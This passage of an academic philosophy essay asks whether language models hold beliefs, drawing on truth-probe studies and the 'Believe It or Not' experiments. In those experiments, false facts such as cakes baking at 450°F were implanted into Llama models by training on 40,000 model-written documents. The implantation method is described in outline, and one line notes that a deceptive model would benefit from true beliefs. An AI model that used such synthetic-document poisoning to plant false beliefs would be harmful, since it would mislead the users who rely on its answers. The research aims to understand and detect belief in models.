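People believe some things more firmly than others, and researchers often report that a model is, say, 75 percent confident of an answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three ways to arrive at such a number. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They can ask it 100 times who directed the film and count how often it names Fincher. Or they can ask whether the claim that Fincher directed it is true or false and read off the probability that the model gives to the word "True".

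Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean these reports literally, rather than using "confidence" as shorthand for a useful number. Developers say they want models to be honest about how sure they are, and they distinguish this from merely imitating a person whose estimates are reliable. That distinction makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own to report. Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether it does. They add that even if it does, the three methods may fail to measure it. For example, a model might name Fincher 95 times out of 100 but report 75 percent confidence, and it isn't obvious which number we should accept.

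With people, researchers can use money. They ask for a probability *x* and pay 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim turns out to be true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it turns out to be false. For someone whose actual confidence is *p*, the expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²),

which is highest when *x* = *p*. Anyone who wants as much money as possible should therefore report their real confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't collect the payment and may not care about money.

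### Four standards for a belief inside a network

Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way the network marks a statement as true or false and uses that mark in producing its output. The main tool is again the probe, which receives the network's inner activity but not the statement that produced it. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

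| Standard | What it requires | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | Train a probe on plain truths and falsehoods, then try it on new ones |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together | Compare the probe's verdicts on a statement, its negation and its paraphrases |
| Uniformity | The same representation works for different subjects | Train a probe on statements about cities, then try it on plants |
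| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Alter the representation and see whether the model's answers get worse |

To illustrate the last standard, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change its inner activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

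The accuracy standard applies to the representation as a whole, so it allows a false belief about cakes if the same representation is accurate about most other things. The reason is much the same as Davidson's for thinking that an interpreter must take a speaker to be right about most ordinary things.

Uniformity is the least secure of the four conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein require it partly because a representation that took a different form for every subject would be no use to researchers. They accept that a network could keep track of truth differently for each subject, and that it would then have beliefs in some sense. So a model whose representation fails this test may still have beliefs.

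### What truth probes have found

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that they could use probes to detect from a model's internal activity whether statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" were true. Their data contained no negative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and on a set of common facts the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Training the probes on other negative sentences didn't solve the problem. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short account of this work, reports that they used LLaMA 30B and also found failings in a method that trains probes without labels showing which statements are true.

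A probe can go wrong in this way because truth correlates with many other properties in any set of simple, settled facts. For instance, the true statements are also easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. A probe that has learned one of these properties will look just like a truth detector until someone tests it on true statements that lack the property or false statements that have it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence that models represent truth differently in positive and negative statements, even when the statements are about the same cities.

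Later probes did better. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues trained a probe in 2024 that used the activity in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model, to distinguish clear truths from falsehoods with 94 percent accuracy. The survey concludes that a model can sometimes tell what is right even when it gives a wrong answer. This seems correct for simple facts, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses what the probe detects.

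Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They found that large models did well on accuracy, and that pushing a network's activity in the direction the probe had identified changed its behavior reliably, as the use standard requires. Training probes on varied data yielded a direction that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than accuracy alone, and moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, since people contradict themselves too. But when a model's verdicts on a statement and its paraphrase differ, there is room for doubt about what it believes.

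Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods of this kind are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behavior. The history of the negated sentences supports their argument. The best test would compare what probes find inside a model with what the model does in many different situations.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

The cake experiment did this. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia's withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

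- *Prompting.* They put a persuasive text at the start of the conversation.
- *Direct editing.* They changed particular weights so that the model would associate, for example, baking cakes with 450°F.
- *Training on documents.* They had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the false fact for granted, then trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

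They first tested whether the model applied the false fact to other tasks. It had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and training on documents both affected answers across a wide range of tasks, but direct editing mostly failed.

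Next they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. They also had a second model argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the most absurd claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning did little to make models drop the false claim. In a test with a different model, Qwen 3-32B, the reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still ended with 450°F.

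Slocum and colleagues count this robustness as a sign of real belief, and it is certainly a sign that the model wasn't just playing along. But a believer should also respond to evidence, and a system that nothing could persuade would fail Schwitzgebel's last condition. When chimpanzees learned that the apple they had seen was only a picture, they tended to change their choice. The warning about false training similarly undermined the model's evidence for 450°F, but it had little effect. In the model's defense, the warning didn't identify which of its many beliefs was false, and a model may have no record of where it learned something.

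Finally, they trained a probe on the model's internal activations to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. Whether the model had been prompted with the false claim or trained on documents asserting it, the probe usually classified that claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most absurd claims.

A stricter test gave a different result. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They then trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. These probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise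 than ordinary web pages do. The probes may have picked up traces of that style, so the fact that they caught a claim doesn't show that the model disbelieved it.

The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. Saying simply that the model believed the law, or that it didn't, would be misleading. Schwitzgebel's account treats such mixed behavior as an in-between case of belief, which seems right.

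### Which world is the belief about?

Slocum and colleagues built each set of documents around a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. One could therefore suggest that the model has a true belief about that world rather than a false belief about ours.

An externalist has good reason to reject this. The model that wrote the documents and the model that read them both got the word "cake" from texts by people who bake. No cake from the described world has ever affected anybody, because there are no such cakes. On Evans's account, the word would come to refer to something else only if it acquired a new main source of information, and the invented documents only add false information about cakes. So the model has a false belief about real cakes.

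The answer would be different if the same documents came from a place where they were true. One of the implanted facts was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Imagine a distant planet where his double did reject it, and where reporters wrote exactly these documents. Everything else that was ever written there also matches our own texts, although there the earlier reports that the golfer had joined were mistaken. Engineers on both planets train a network in the same way and end up with the same weights. According to the externalist, our network has a false belief about Johnson, and theirs has a true belief about his double. (Cakes are a worse example, because a similar dessert on another planet may simply be cake.)

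An internalist will say that the two networks share a content. It may be a narrow content of Fodor's kind, which yields a falsehood on our planet and a truth on the other. Or it may be a description, such as "the famous golfer of that name", which picks out a different man in each place. But an internalist doesn't have to say that our network's belief is about the world in the documents. Nobody lives in that world, and the network operates in ours, so its belief is true or false of our world. Internalists and externalists agree that our network is wrong about Johnson and about cakes, but disagree about whether the distant network believes the same thing.

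Perhaps, though, the model doesn't believe the claim but represents it only as part of a story. People can know that Frodo returned to the Shire without having a false belief about any real place. Shanahan uses this example to argue that a bare model's behavior doesn't distinguish fact from fiction, because the model predicts likely words in either case. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their stricter probes relied partly on features connected with hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the network may represent implanted facts somewhat like suppositions.

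For the more plausible facts, the model's behavior counts against this interpretation. Someone who knew the 450°F figure only from a story wouldn't program an oven with it, or repeat it when told to say what they actually believed. The interpretation fits prompted models better, since they often gave up the claim under pressure. It may also fit some of what the model did with the inverse cube law.

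McGinn's weak thesis doesn't affect these examples, because cakes, golfers and gravity all exist. It would matter if the documents described an imaginary mineral. Even if the training went the same way and the model passed every test of belief, the weak thesis implies that it couldn't have beliefs about that mineral. As with phlogiston, we would need another account of what the model believed.

### Who has the belief?

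"The model believes that cakes bake at 450°F" could be about several things. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest an interpretation by distinguishing two kinds of human belief. Ruth believes that Paris is in France even while thinking about something else, and sometimes she thinks it consciously. In a language model, the weights would store beliefs of the first kind, and the network's activity during a conversation would correspond to the second. But a file of weights on a disk does nothing by itself, much like Shanahan's encyclopedia, so it is more plausible to credit such beliefs to a system running those weights.

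Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the things we talk to are virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than abstract models or pieces of hardware. He argues that these entities have "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs. Suppose one user tells a chatbot that her flight leaves at six while another tells the same chatbot that his leaves at nine. If the model were the only believer, it would have to keep track of both flights. But each conversation contains information about only one flight, and that information determines what the chatbot says there.

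A third candidate is the character that a model plays. If a user asks for a scene with a baker who insists on 500°F, the belief about temperature seems to belong to the baker, as Hamlet's beliefs belong to Hamlet. The helpful assistant is also partly a character. Shanahan describes how developers could turn a bare model into a chatbot by starting its text with a note that what follows is a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI agent. If we deny that characters ever really believe anything, we have to deny it of the assistant too.

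One way to proceed is to ask what would make the claim about cakes disappear:

| Source of the claim | When it disappears | Most natural bearer |
|---|---|---|
| Training on documents | When someone changes the weights again | Any system running those weights |
| A statement in the conversation | When the conversation ends | That conversation |
| A role the user has assigned | When the role ends | The character, within the story |

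Playing a role can also depend on beliefs that the character lacks. To play a student who keeps getting capital cities wrong, a model has to avoid saying "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. It can do this reliably only if something in the system represents Paris as the right answer. In such cases it makes sense to ascribe one belief to the student and the opposite belief to the system playing the part. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a model that wanted to deceive people would also do better with more true beliefs.

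How strongly inconsistency counts against ascribing a belief depends on what is supposed to hold the belief. If a model ranks waffles above eggs in one conversation and reverses the ranking in the next, that counts against a lasting preference in the weights, but each conversation may still be consistent. A contradiction within a single conversation is harder to explain away.

It also affects what the beliefs can be about. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a photograph of her cat, Biscuit, who has never appeared in any training text. On the strong thesis, a system must have interacted with Biscuit, at least through the photograph or the user's words, to have beliefs about him. Only this conversation has done so, so another conversation running on the same weights could have beliefs about cats, but not about Biscuit.
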